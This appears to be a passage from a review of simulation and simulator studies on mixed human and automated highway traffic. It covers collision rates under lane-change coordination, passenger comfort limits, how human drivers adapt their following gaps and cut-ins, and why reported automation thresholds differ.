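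Reducing collisions does not always require radio communication, however. In dense traffic, vehicles that followed the simple rules of the IDM and MOBIL without communicating sometimes had fewer collisions than jointly planned vehicles. The simple rules discouraged lane changes when the neighbouring lanes were full, whereas the joint planner kept searching for the fastest path and changed lanes more often. A third controller, which had learned by trial and error as the only automated vehicle on the road, had the most collisions of the three when the researchers put many copies of it together.

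The study is less informative about delay, because the program removed crashed vehicles from the road. A controller that caused more collisions left more space for the remaining vehicles, which shortened their journeys. Each result is also an average of only five 80-second runs, so the pattern across shares of automated vehicles is more reliable than any individual collision rate.

PALCAS, a priority-aware lane change advisory system that Ibork and colleagues published in April 2026, uses roadside units to coordinate lane changes. The units signal each automated vehicle to change lanes, adjust its speed or carry on, and give priority to vehicles close to their exits. They use reinforcement learning, periodically combine what they have learned through a central server, and exchange information about traffic on their sections.

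The researchers tested the system on a simulated 2.4-kilometre, five-lane highway with three on-ramps and three off-ramps. They compared it with a single controller for the whole highway, with units that learned separately and shared no information, and with a version of PALCAS that gave no reward for moving towards an exit at the right time. The table gives the percentage of automated vehicles that collided.

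| Share of automated vehicles | PALCAS | Single controller | Units that share nothing | PALCAS without exit priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.63 | 4.80 | 8.00 | 35.97 |
| 10% | 5.70 | 3.22 | 8.31 | 35.21 |
| 20% | 4.99 | 4.73 | 7.51 | 34.79 |
| 40% | 3.70 | 3.04 | 8.12 | 27.80 |
| 60% | 2.45 | 3.05 | 10.00 | 26.32 |

With PALCAS, the collision rate fell by more than half when the share of automated vehicles rose from 5% to 60%. The rate rose slightly when automated vehicles exchanged no information, so this exchange probably explains why PALCAS benefited from a higher share. Results at low shares varied widely from run to run, so the small rise between 5% and 10% is not meaningful.

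Exit priority made a larger difference than sharing. At a share of 60%, adding exit priority cut the collision rate from 26.32% to 2.45%, with communication unchanged. Vehicles that move over early don't have to force their way across several lanes just before the exit. This gain comes from better decisions about when to change lanes, and a driverless vehicle with a map could make many of those decisions without communicating. Ibork and colleagues did not test vehicles that relied only on their own sensors, so the total contribution of communication is unknown.

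The single controller had the lowest collision rate up to a share of 40%, but its vehicles often missed their exits. At a share of 60%, only 40% of them took the correct exit, compared with 94% under PALCAS. Its collision rate may have been low partly because its vehicles skipped some lane changes.

All of these collision rates are unrealistically high. Even in PALCAS's best result, one automated vehicle in 41 crashed on a road 2.4 kilometres long, roughly 5,000 times the rate of police-reported crashes per mile in ordinary American traffic. The researchers also set the demand at 3,200 vehicles per lane per hour, well above the peak flows on real highways. We can use the figures to rank the four controllers under these conditions, but not to predict how many crashes a real system would have.

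The number of automated vehicles that crash can rise even as the collision rate per automated vehicle falls. At a share of 5% and a collision rate of 5.63%, about 3 in every 1,000 vehicles on the highway are automated and crash. At a share of 60% and a rate of 2.45%, the number is about 15. To find out whether the highway became safer, the researchers would also have to count collisions among human drivers and run the same traffic with no automated vehicles.

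## Driving comfort

A vehicle can avoid a collision and still jolt its passengers. Studies of comfort measure longitudinal acceleration (speeding up and braking), lateral acceleration (lane changes and curves), and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Some also count how often a vehicle brakes harder than a set limit.

### How much acceleration people accept

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on which motions people dislike. Twenty-three university staff and students sat in a car body on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, they felt 136 short pushes forwards, backwards or sideways, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks of up to 15 m/s³. They rated each push against a reference worth 100 points, so one that felt twice as uncomfortable scored 200. Afterwards they matched scores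 to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible".

The table gives the highest peak acceleration for each label, in m/s², for a smooth push with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³. Any peak acceleration above the value in the last row is labeled "terrible".

| Label | Forwards | Backwards (as in braking) | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
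| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

The researchers suggest 1.23 m/s², the top of the "so-so" range, as the limit of acceptable acceleration for forward motion. They also cite a limit of about 1.47 m/s² from Hoberock's 1976 survey of public transport. Hoberock thought a jerk above 2.94 m/s³ was unlikely to be acceptable.

These limits are less certain for highway braking. The platform could move no faster than 0.81 m/s (about 3 km/h), so participants never felt a change in speed as large as a car slowing from 100 to 80 km/h. Each push also ended with an equal push in the opposite direction, which may hide part of the difference between speeding up and braking. Some participants disliked not knowing what was coming, so people who can see why a car is braking may accept more.

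On average, participants found pushes with higher jerk slightly more comfortable, although six of the 23 felt the opposite. Higher jerk probably felt more comfortable because it made the push shorter at the same peak acceleration. A push peaking at 0.75 m/s² lasted 1.2 seconds with a peak jerk of 4 m/s³, but only 0.3 seconds at 15 m/s³. The result doesn't show that jerk is harmless when hard braking follows it, and de Winkel and colleagues don't rule out that high jerk adds to discomfort.

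Other researchers use very different limits. *Development of a Connected and Automated Vehicle Longitudinal Control Model* (2020) treats a jerk of up to 1 m/s³ as comfortable and up to 2 m/s³ as acceptable. An international standard for adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits jerk during braking to 2.5 or 5 m/s³, depending on speed. Part of the disagreement comes from data processing. Because jerk is the slope of the acceleration curve, small sensor errors can look like large jolts, and smoothing out these errors can also remove real jolts.

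Comfort limits for braking also vary. *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State* describes a collision-avoidance system whose designers considered 4 m/s² comfortable, more than three times the limit from the platform experiment. A simulation can therefore show few uncomfortable events only because its limit is high.

Passengers' comfort depends on more than acceleration and jerk. A car travelling steadily five metres behind a truck has almost no jerk, but its passengers may well feel unsafe. Peng, Wei and Solernou (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, therefore studied closeness to other objects as well as the vehicle's motion. Motion sickness builds up over minutes of slow, repeated movement, so a long series of gentle speed changes can make passengers sick even when a single hard stop, though very uncomfortable, would not.

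### Braking hard in half a second

Suppose a car's braking rises from zero to 5 m/s² in half a second. Its jerk is 5 / 0.5 = 10 m/s³, more than three times Hoberock's limit, and its deceleration is more than four times the "so-so" limit of 1.13 m/s². A 75 kg passenger needs a force of 375 newtons to slow down with the car, about the weight of a 38 kg load, and most of that force has to come from the seat belt and bracing. At a jerk of 1 m/s³, the same braking would take five seconds to build up, which would give the passenger time to brace.

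However, gentle braking requires a larger gap. A car needs about 5.6 seconds to slow by 5 m/s without exceeding 1.13 m/s² of braking or 1 m/s³ of jerk. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 13.9 metres in that time. The gap in the earlier cut-in example was 15 metres, so a follower that began braking this gently as soon as the lane change started would end up only about one metre behind the other car. To respond comfortably to such a tight cut-in, the follower therefore has to start braking before the lane change begins. Starting two seconds earlier would leave a gap of 11 metres.

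### Fewer waves and more cut-ins

A rising share of automated vehicles can improve comfort by damping stop-and-go waves. On the ring track described earlier, one controlled car cut hard braking across all the cars by at least 74%. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) reports that speeds became more even as the share of connected automated vehicles rose, and that some vehicles no longer had to stop.

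*Stochastic and Dynamic Fundamental Diagram for Mixed Traffic* (2026) calculated how widely flow and density swing during a disturbance. The area covered by those swings shrank by 19% as the share of automated vehicles rose from 0% to 100%. This indicates smoother driving only indirectly, because the calculation describes the traffic stream and not what passengers feel. A higher share of vehicles with ordinary ACC that amplifies disturbances could make braking worse.

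Cut-ins can make the ride in an automated vehicle less comfortable. A cautious vehicle leaves a gap that other drivers may enter, and then brakes to restore it. If human drivers make most of the sharp cut-ins, each automated vehicle encounters the most when the share of automated vehicles is low, because nearly all the drivers around it are human. The total number of times human drivers cut in sharply on automated vehicles would peak at a share of about 50%, like other encounters between the two kinds of vehicle.

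Passengers in the first automated vehicles could therefore have the least comfortable ride, because many human drivers would cut in and there would be too few damping vehicles to smooth the traffic flow. This is an inference from how the two effects work, and no study has measured them together on a highway.

### Comfort at different shares

The clearest figures by share of automated vehicles come from traffic without lanes. Syed, Rostami-Shahrbabaki and Bogenberger (2025), in *Can Human Drivers and Connected Autonomous Vehicles Co-exist in Lane-Free Traffic?*, simulated a ring road one kilometre long and 10.2 metres wide. The automated vehicles communicated, spread out across the full width and "nudged" slower ones aside. Human drivers did not respond to nudging, so the automated vehicles had to slow down and find a way past them.

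At a density of 200 vehicles per kilometre, replacing 20% of the automated vehicles with human drivers doubled the standard deviation of longitudinal acceleration from 0.12 to 0.24 m/s². The standard deviation of jerk rose from 0.32 to 0.43 m/s³. Both remained low, partly because the researchers had capped the automated vehicles' jerk at 2 m/s³.

The change would plausibly go in the same direction on an ordinary highway, but its size may be quite different. Highway vehicles can't shift sideways whenever they meet a slower one, and most automated vehicles on real roads have no radio link to others. On a ring, the automated vehicles also keep meeting the same human drivers, which Syed and colleagues say may exaggerate the disruption.

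*Trust-MARL* (2025) comes closer to a real highway, with a simulated on-ramp and automated shares of 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%. In the densest traffic, fully automated vehicles had a jerk of 1.5 m/s³ when they merged by fixed rules. A controller that learned from experience and estimated how far it could trust nearby vehicles to cooperate nearly halved jerk, to 0.8 m/s³, at the same share. The size of that gain is doubtful, though, because the improvement over fixed rules was only 7.4% in another of the paper's tests in dense traffic.

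Simulations of ordinary multi-lane roads seldom report how comfort changes with the share of automated vehicles. Andreotti, Selpi and Boyraz Baykas (2023), in *Potential impact of autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic from simulation*, modelled three-lane roads in Gothenburg with automated shares from 0% to 100%, but counted uncomfortable braking only at 50%. Among the 1% of vehicles they monitored, they recorded between 279 and 400 instances of braking at 4 to 5.9 m/s² in a day. The number was lowest when each vehicle was modelled as expecting the one ahead to brake as hard as it would itself.

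The study classed braking as uncomfortable from 4 m/s² in human-driven cars and from 6 m/s² in automated ones. Automated cars may be able to brake harder safely, but their passengers feel the same force, so braking at 5 m/s² is uncomfortable in either kind of car.

Andreotti and colleagues reported conflicts at every share, rising from 52 with no automated cars to 221 when all cars were automated. The main cause was how early the automated cars moved over for an exit or a lane they would need later. When the researchers set this tendency to move over early to its lowest level, the 80% share had the fewest conflicts of the automated shares compared. Conflicts are only a rough guide to comfort, since a vehicle can have a low time to collision without braking hard, but the result suggests that how automated cars change lanes matters as much as their share.

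### Predicting a lane change

An automated vehicle that predicts another car will cut in can respond before that car crosses the lane line. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, tested this by simulating a car that merges dangerously close in front of an automated vehicle. In one version, the automated vehicle reacted only once the other car was in its lane. In the other two, it predicted the merge about 2.5 seconds before the car crossed the line, braking early in one and moving to a free lane in the other.

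The late response ended in a collision, and the two early ones did not. The table covers the three seconds before that collision, excluding the impact.

| Measure | Late braking | Early braking | Moving to another lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak braking (m/s²) | 6.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Peak longitudinal jerk (m/s³) | 11.9 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Peak lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Weighted average acceleration (m/s²) | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.53 |

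Early braking prevented the crash and cut jerk by about two-thirds, but the ride was still rough. Deceleration peaked at 4.4 m/s², nearly four times the limit from the platform experiment. A gentler controller might also have prevented the crash, since time to collision never fell below 3.9 seconds. With that much time, a vehicle approaching a car that holds its speed would need to brake that hard only if the gap were closing at about 34 m/s (more than 120 km/h).

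The last row uses ISO 2631-1, an international vibration standard that gives more weight to the frequencies people notice most. By that measure, early braking was hardly better than late braking, partly because the early-braking vehicle braked for all three seconds instead of only the last one. In the platform experiment, the same weighting predicted discomfort poorly and peak acceleration predicted it much better, so the first two rows are probably the better guide.

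Moving to another lane was by far the smoothest option, but it needs a free lane. Manzour and colleagues simulated this lane change on a three-lane road and the other two responses on two-lane roads. They ran each version three times and took the figures from one representative run. They didn't vary the share of automated vehicles, so the experiment can't show how often a free lane would be available in busy mixed traffic.

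### People in the surrounding cars

Most of these studies measure comfort only in automated vehicles, which leaves out nine out of ten vehicles when the automated share is 10%. This is the main gap in the evidence. Syed and colleagues recorded acceleration and jerk only in automated vehicles, and Manzour and colleagues in a single one. If that vehicle had changed lanes in front of a human driver, the driver's braking would not appear in the results.

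Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TGLD*, measured jerk in both automated and human-driven cars. In their simulator, 36 people drove while an automated car tried to merge from a ramp near them. Peak jerk was consistently lower in the automated car than in the human-driven one, where it reached 2.47 m/s³. But the experiment had no human-driven merging car for comparison, so the higher jerk may just be how people drive. A highway study would need to record hard braking in every vehicle and report automated and human-driven vehicles separately at each share of automated vehicles.

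### Smooth braking and short gaps

Short gaps raise capacity but leave less room to brake gently. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows evenly by Δv over D seconds. The follower keeps a time gap T, responds after a delay τ, and brakes evenly until it matches the new speed at the correct gap. It then needs

braking = Δv / (D + 2·(T − τ))

The time gap helps because the same gap is a shorter distance at a lower speed, so the follower can close up by the difference as it slows. The table gives the braking the follower needs, in m/s², when the vehicle ahead brakes at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds, slowing by 5 m/s.

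| Time gap (s) | No delay | 0.5-second delay | 1.0-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

When the delay is longer than the time gap, the follower has to brake harder than the vehicle ahead. When the delay is shorter, the follower can brake more gently and give the vehicle behind it a smoother speed to follow.

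A vehicle that keeps a fixed distance cannot use its gap to soften braking, because the gap should not shrink as the vehicle slows. *A Hybrid Vehicle Platoon for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) found a higher maximum jerk in platoons with fixed distances than in those with fixed time gaps. A hybrid design, with a longer time gap in front of the leading vehicle, did at least as well as the fixed time gap. However, this concentrates the buffer where another driver on a highway is most likely to cut in.

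In the lane-free simulation, increasing traffic flow also made rides less comfortable. One controller opened paths for automated vehicles to pass human drivers, which raised flow by up to about 10%. In the densest traffic, with 20% human drivers, it also increased the standard deviation of acceleration from 0.25 to 0.37 m/s² and that of jerk from 0.38 to 0.55 m/s³, because the vehicles had to change position more often.

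Radio communication between vehicles eases the trade-off between short gaps and a smooth ride by shortening the delay. With almost no delay, a vehicle using cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) at a 0.6-second gap needs about the same braking as an ACC car with a 1.5-second gap and a one-second delay. Behind a human-driven car that transmits nothing, the CACC vehicle has to lengthen its gap to keep the ride equally smooth, and most CACC vehicles would be in this position when their share of traffic is low.

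## How human drivers respond to automated vehicles

Most of the simulations described so far use the same rules for human drivers at every share of automated vehicles. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, warns that real drivers might change their habits as they meet more automated vehicles, through something like social contagion. If people follow 10% more closely once half the traffic is automated, a simulation that leaves out this change will give incorrect estimates of both capacity and conflicts at that share.

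Drivers could adapt in at least three ways, and each would affect different vehicles. They may keep a different gap behind an automated vehicle than behind a human driver. If vehicles are in random order, this changes at most a quarter of all following pairs. Drivers may also copy the gaps they see around them, which would change how they follow other human drivers too. Or they may exploit vehicles they expect to yield, for instance by cutting in close.

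Average gaps can change even if no driver adapts. A driver who always keeps 1.5 seconds behind cars and 2.0 seconds behind trucks will average a longer gap on a road with more trucks.

### Behind an automated vehicle

Drivers often follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a field experiment in which drivers kept a shorter distance behind an automated vehicle. An analysis of Waymo's recordings also found shorter headways and smoother acceleration. In a simulator test by Jo and colleagues, drivers' maximum acceleration was 44% lower behind the automated vehicle.

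Drivers may follow an automated vehicle more closely because they trust it or because it drives steadily. A steady leader seldom forces the follower to brake and fall back, so the gap may shrink even if the follower doesn't know that the leader is automated. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary the leader's appearance and driving style independently. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah did this in a simulator study, *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, using a lead vehicle that looked automated or ordinary and drove in an automated or a human style. Their fitted parameters for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) suggest that people wanted shorter time gaps and smaller standstill gaps behind automated vehicles.

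### Do drivers copy the gaps around them?

In the SWOV experiment by de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, participants drove the same route three times, with automated vehicles making up 0%, 50% and 100% of the other traffic. The automated vehicles kept a minimum headway of 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the simulated human drivers. As the automated share rose, participants shortened their own headways and matched the speed of the vehicle ahead more closely, as would be expected if they were copying the automated vehicles.

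Stange and colleagues also found shorter headways, but the automated vehicles in their study left long gaps. These vehicles stayed at least 2.75 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.2 seconds for the simulated human drivers. If participants had copied the automated vehicles, their headways should have grown. Participants also drove more slowly as the share of automated vehicles rose, so their average headway may have fallen because cautious vehicles held them up and they spent more time close behind another vehicle.

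The largest of these experiments also provides evidence against copying. Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) had 160 people drive on a simulated highway among cautious or aggressive automated vehicles, some recognisable as automated and some not. The table shows how participants' average headway changed compared with traffic without automated vehicles.

| Automated share | Among aggressive vehicles | Among cautious vehicles |
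|---|---|---|
| 25% | −11.1% | −9.9% |
| 50% | −8.6% | −16.6% |
| 75% | −13.2% | −17.3% |

At automated shares of 50% and 75%, human drivers shortened their headways more around cautious automated vehicles than around aggressive ones. Around aggressive vehicles, most of the reduction was already present at 25%. Saljoqi and colleagues found that drivers' stress and comfort accounted for part of the link between automated vehicles and headways, so people may follow more closely when the traffic around them feels calm.

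The same drivers also matched the speed of the vehicle ahead more steadily, with the standard deviation of relative speed falling by 4.5% to 6.2% regardless of the automated vehicles' driving style or appearance. This favours the simpler explanation, that the traffic itself was steadier, because drivers did not have to recognise an automated vehicle to benefit.

Human drivers may still copy the gaps that automated vehicles keep when those gaps are conspicuously short. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which people shortened their headways while driving next to automated platoons with short gaps between vehicles. But copying cannot be the general rule if long gaps have the same effect as short ones.

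### Apparent adaptation with fixed rules

In the 2025 paper, Saljoqi and colleagues also used the drives of those 160 people to set the behavior of the simulated human drivers in VISSIM, a commercial microsimulation program. They then varied the share of automated vehicles. These vehicles had adaptive cruise control (ACC) with a gap of 1 second in the aggressive version and 3 seconds in the cautious one.

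As the share of automated vehicles rose, the simulated human drivers kept shorter headways and braked more gently. They changed lanes more often among cautious vehicles, whose 3-second gaps left room to do so, and less often among aggressive ones, whose 1-second gaps seldom did. The human drivers followed the same rules at every share, so these changes, which Saljoqi and colleagues call behavioural adaptation, came only from the traffic around them. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation leaves out deliberate changes arising from trust and emotion.

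Changes in the surrounding traffic could also explain part of the shorter headway measured among real drivers. A simulation in which human drivers follow fixed rules already reproduces that effect, so a modeller who adds the whole measured reduction might count part of it twice.

### Sixty-three drivers among automated trucks

The simulator experiment by Chen and colleagues separates changes in drivers' behaviour from changes in who follows whom. Sixty-three licensed drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a simulated 12.7-kilometre stretch of three-lane motorway with three weaving sections. Each made up to four drives of about eight minutes. Automated trucks made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the traffic, with the shares presented in random order. The trucks were 15 metres long and travelled in groups of two or three. In the lanes reserved for them, they used cooperative adaptive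 cruise control (CACC) with a target headway of 3 seconds.

| Automated-truck share | Following time spent behind a truck | Gap under 1.5 s, all following | Gap under 1.5 s, behind a car | Gap under 1.5 s, behind a truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8% | 28.5% | 29.4% | 16.0% |
| 40% | 15.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% | 15.6% |
| 60% | 25.5% | 24.7% | 29.9% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 47.6% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 11.7% |

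Drivers spent less time at short gaps as the share of trucks rose, mainly because they were following trucks more often. Whether they followed a truck or another kind of vehicle, their time at short gaps did not change significantly with the share of trucks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect came entirely from which vehicles people followed.

The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Short gaps fell from about 28% of following time at a 20% share of automated vehicles to 18% at an 80% share. If drivers had followed each kind of vehicle as they did at the 20% share, the change in the mix of lead vehicles would have reduced short gaps only to about 23%. The other 5 points come from fewer short gaps behind both cars and trucks at the highest share. Those differences may be chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a small change in behaviour.

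The longer gaps arose mostly because drivers stayed farther back from trucks. They were within 3 seconds of the vehicle ahead for 39% of the time they spent following trucks, compared with 56% for cars. When they did follow closely, they kept similar gaps behind both. The researchers fitted the IDM to these stretches and found a typical gap at 95 km/h of 1.58 seconds behind cars and 1.73 seconds behind trucks, a difference that could not be distinguished from zero. Differences between drivers were far larger. Typical gaps ranged from 1.0 second for the tenth of drivers who followed most closely to 2.4 seconds for the tenth who stayed farthest back. A simulation that gives every human driver the same gap therefore leaves out more variation than one that uses the same gap behind cars and trucks.

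Longer gaps did not reduce the number of rear-end conflicts. The researchers counted a conflict whenever time to collision (TTC) with the vehicle ahead fell to 1.5 seconds or less, excluding the 300 metres before each merge. They recorded 113 conflicts, about 4 per 100 kilometres, and the rate did not depend on the share of trucks. Most conflicts happened in the weaving sections when a driver closed quickly on a slower vehicle, which extra distance in steady following does little to prevent.

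Every truck was automated, so the experiment can't show whether people kept a greater distance because of the automation or the size of the vehicle. Older road studies found that drivers followed light trucks and vans more closely than cars. It is therefore uncertain whether drivers on a real motorway would follow automated vehicles more or less closely than other vehicles, although any difference would shift the average following distance as the share of automated vehicles changes.

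### Dedicated lanes near ramps

The same experiment tested whether the position of a lane reserved for automated vehicles affects the people driving beside it. Vehicles that enter or leave such a lane near a ramp add lane changes where others are already merging. Each participant drove in only one of four conditions. In three of them, the reserved lane extended 150 metres beyond both ends of the 1.5-kilometre weaving section, matched the section exactly, or stopped 150 metres short at both ends. The fourth had no reserved lane.

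| Reserved lane | Drivers | Conflicts | Conflicts per 100 km (95% interval) | Time through a weaving section (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 m | 16 | 13 | 1.5 (0.7–3.3) | 58.0 |
| 1,500 m | 17 | 43 | 4.9 (2.7–9.0) | 57.8 |
| 1,200 m | 15 | 31 | 4.0 (2.1–7.6) | 59.4 |
| None | 15 | 26 | 3.2 (1.7–6.1) | 58.6 |

The layout had no detectable effect on following gaps, conflicts, speed or travel time. The travel time result is informative because it rules out differences of more than about 5 seconds per section. The safety results are much less informative because the study had about half of the 116 participants the researchers estimated they would need to detect a medium-sized effect.

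The longest reserved lane had less than a third of the conflict rate of the lane that matched the weaving section. This could be because automated trucks changed lanes outside the section instead of within it. But the group with the longest lane also had more women and more people over 30, and Chen and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis. Their experiment also doesn't show how lane length affects capacity, which depends on how all the vehicles use the reserved lane.

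### Exploiting vehicles that yield

A driver who expects an automated vehicle to brake can take a gap that they would refuse in front of a human driver. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) presented such situations to 36 drivers in a web-based experiment. Aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to act aggressively towards an automated vehicle than towards a human driver. They also felt more anxious and less comfortable, so they may not have been acting only to take advantage of the automated vehicle.

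*Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (*Accident Analysis and Prevention*, July 2026) tested whether people drive differently as the share of automated vehicles changes. Thirty-six people drove in simulated traffic with 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% automated vehicles, which drove defensively. The researchers measured how much distance participants left around them when changing lanes and how often they turned left without yielding.

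As the share of automated vehicles rose, aggressive and moderate human drivers took more advantage of them when changing lanes, but only aggressive drivers did so in left turns. Defensive drivers showed no significant change in either situation. The paper concludes that a higher share of automated vehicles may make mixed traffic less safe by encouraging some drivers to behave more aggressively.

The lane-change result is the most relevant to highways. It is good evidence that drivers differ in how they respond to automated vehicles. However, the 36 participants were divided among three driving styles, an average of 12 per group, which may partly explain why the effect among defensive drivers was not significant. The experiment also measured risky choices rather than collisions, and an automated vehicle that reacts quickly can allow a tight cut-in to end without a collision.

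If human drivers are equally willing to cut in on automated vehicles whatever the automated share of traffic, the number of cut-ins peaks at a share of 50%. If they exploited automated vehicles more as that share p rose, so that their willingness to cut in grew in proportion to p, the number would vary as p²(1 − p) and peak at 67%. There would be fewer human drivers at that share than at 50%, but each would be more willing to cut in.

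Two other experiments had conflicting results on whether drivers treat automated vehicles differently from human-driven ones. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* describes a Dutch field test with 18 drivers and a car that only appeared to drive itself. Participants accepted shorter gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car. In a city-driving simulator at TRL, a British transport research organisation, people pulled into smaller gaps at a junction when more of the traffic was automated, but the gaps they accepted were about the same size in front of automated and human-driven vehicles. If drivers did the same on highways, the added risk would also affect human drivers, who may respond more slowly than automated vehicles.

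### Simulator driving and real driving

Drivers in a simulator can make mistakes without hurting anyone. About 50 of the 113 conflicts that Chen and colleagues recorded coincided with a logged contact, or roughly one contact every 57 kilometres. Even if only some of these were collisions between vehicles, the rate is thousands of times that of police-reported crashes on American roads. The participants accepted or failed to avoid so many contacts that their behaviour is a poor guide to how often drivers would take a dangerous gap on a real highway.

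Simulator results are more trustworthy for steady following than for cut-ins. In their review of simulator research, Chen and colleagues cite a comparison that found no significant difference between the headways people chose in a simulator and on the road. Another comparison found that simulator drivers braked less, responded more slowly and were less sensitive to closing speed, differences that matter more in a cut-in than in steady traffic. People wearing virtual-reality headsets also typically judge distances to be about three-quarters of their modelled length, so they will leave a truck more room than they would on the road.

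Changes that come from practice can look like adaptation to automated vehicles. Participants in the truck experiment shortened their average gap by 0.13 seconds with each successive drive, or about 0.4 seconds from the first to the last. By comparison, the average gap was only 0.34 seconds longer at an 80% automated share than at 20%. Random ordering and a statistical correction separated the two effects, which would have been mixed together if the share had always risen from one drive to the next.

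None of these drives lasted more than about 15 minutes, whereas real drivers would encounter automated vehicles for years. They could grow bolder as they learned which vehicles always yield, or lose interest once the vehicles became familiar. Most participants were also young. In the truck experiment, 51 of the 63 were under 30, and the average age of the 160 drivers in Padua was 26.

Whether drivers can recognize an automated vehicle matters most for exploitation, because they can't deliberately target a vehicle they can't identify. A robotaxi covered in sensors is easy to identify, but a car using ACC looks like any other. Applying results from marked or conspicuous vehicles to ACC therefore requires further evidence.

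In the crash records that Teoh and colleagues analysed, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often. If people do follow these cars more closely, other factors have more than offset the added risk. We can't tell from these records how people would drive if a large share of vehicles were automated.

### Adding adaptation to the calculations

If human drivers adapt as much as they did in Padua, this could change whether automated vehicles raise or lower capacity. In the earlier example, human drivers keep a headway of 1.8 seconds and ACC vehicles keep 2.0 seconds behind every vehicle. The last column shortens the human headway by the percentages that Saljoqi and colleagues found when people drove among cautious automated vehicles.

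| ACC share | Capacity, fixed human drivers (vehicles per hour) | Capacity, adapting human drivers (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 25% | 1,946 | 2,097 |
| 50% | 1,895 | 2,056 |
| 75% | 1,846 | 1,923 |

If human drivers don't adapt, ACC lowers capacity at every share. If they do, ACC appears to raise capacity at shares of 25% and 50%, but only because people drive closer together. The capacities in the last column are probably too high, because the Padua experiment used moderate traffic, where many drivers still have room to close up. Drivers in a nearly full lane may already follow as closely as they are willing to.

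Closer following reduces safety because it leaves drivers less time to react. A 17% reduction shortens a 1.5-second gap to 1.24 seconds. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the follower brakes equally hard from the same speed, the follower avoids a collision only by reacting within the time gap. A driver who looks away and takes 1.4 seconds to react would stop in time at the original gap but not at the shorter one. The steadier speeds in the same experiment reduce risk, however, by making sudden braking less common.

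In the version of the earlier conflict model with ordinary mixed pairs, an automated share of 30% cuts conflicts by about 7%. That benefit would disappear if human drivers adapted in ways that raised their own conflict rate by 10%, whether they were following a human-driven or an automated vehicle. At a share of 50%, their rate would have to rise by 40% to cancel the benefit, because there are fewer human drivers and more pairs of automated vehicles. None of the experiments measured how much a given change in headway or boldness alters the conflict rate on a real highway, so a simulation at low shares should at least be run with several assumptions about that effect.

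## Why studies report different thresholds

In simulations of mixed traffic, the reported threshold for automation ranges from 10% to 90% of vehicles, partly because researchers use "threshold" for four different points on a curve.

The break-even share is the one at which an outcome returns to its value with human drivers alone. The worst share is the one at which the outcome is furthest from that value in the harmful direction. Some studies report the share at which harm becomes noticeable, which depends on how large a change the researchers consider important. Others report the share above which more automation brings little or no further gain.

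One curve can contain several of these points. In the earlier conflict model with risky mixed pairs, conflicts are 10% above their all-human level when automated vehicles make up 13% of traffic, peak when the share is 28%, and return to the all-human level when it is 56%. Three papers could each correctly report a different one of these shares as the threshold for the same traffic.

The table sorts figures from the simulations described earlier.

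| Study | Road | Automation | Outcome | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues | Two-lane highway with on-ramp | Own sensors, late response to cut-ins | Aborted lane changes | Harm noticeable above 10% |
| Alms and Wagner | Two-lane motorway | Level 3, all handing back control at one place | Maximum flow | Harm noticeable at 10% to 20% |
| Shin and colleagues (Seoul) | 640 m of US-101 | Levels 4 and 5 | Conflicts | Worst at about 30% |
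| Zhang and colleagues (Tongji) | 640 m of US-101 | CACC, falling back to ACC | Collision-risk index | Worst at 40% to 60% |
| Calvert and colleagues | Several lanes with ramps | Low-level, including ACC | Traffic flow | Break-even at about 70% |
| Ahnan and Yun | Three-lane toll road with close ramps | Cautious automated vehicles | Average speed | Worst at 10%, break-even at 90% to 100% |
| Weaving simulation, 2021 | 600 m, two lanes | Platoons of up to three | Maximum flow | Gains stop at 65% |

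These results conflict less than they appear to. On the same road, late responses at a ramp could become a problem at 10% and total flow could recover at 70%.

The threshold can also differ between outcomes within one study. Calvert and colleagues found better flow at automated shares above 70%, but travel time improved only at a higher share, according to figures in Aittoniemi's (2022) review of motorway automation without radio links, *Evidence on impacts of automated vehicles on traffic flow efficiency and emissions*. With an average gap of 0.9 seconds, trips took up to 5.5% longer at shares from 5% to 80%, and 25.8% less time at 100%. With an average gap of 1.5 seconds, they took 5% to 19% longer at shares from 10% to 90%, and 2% less time at 100%.

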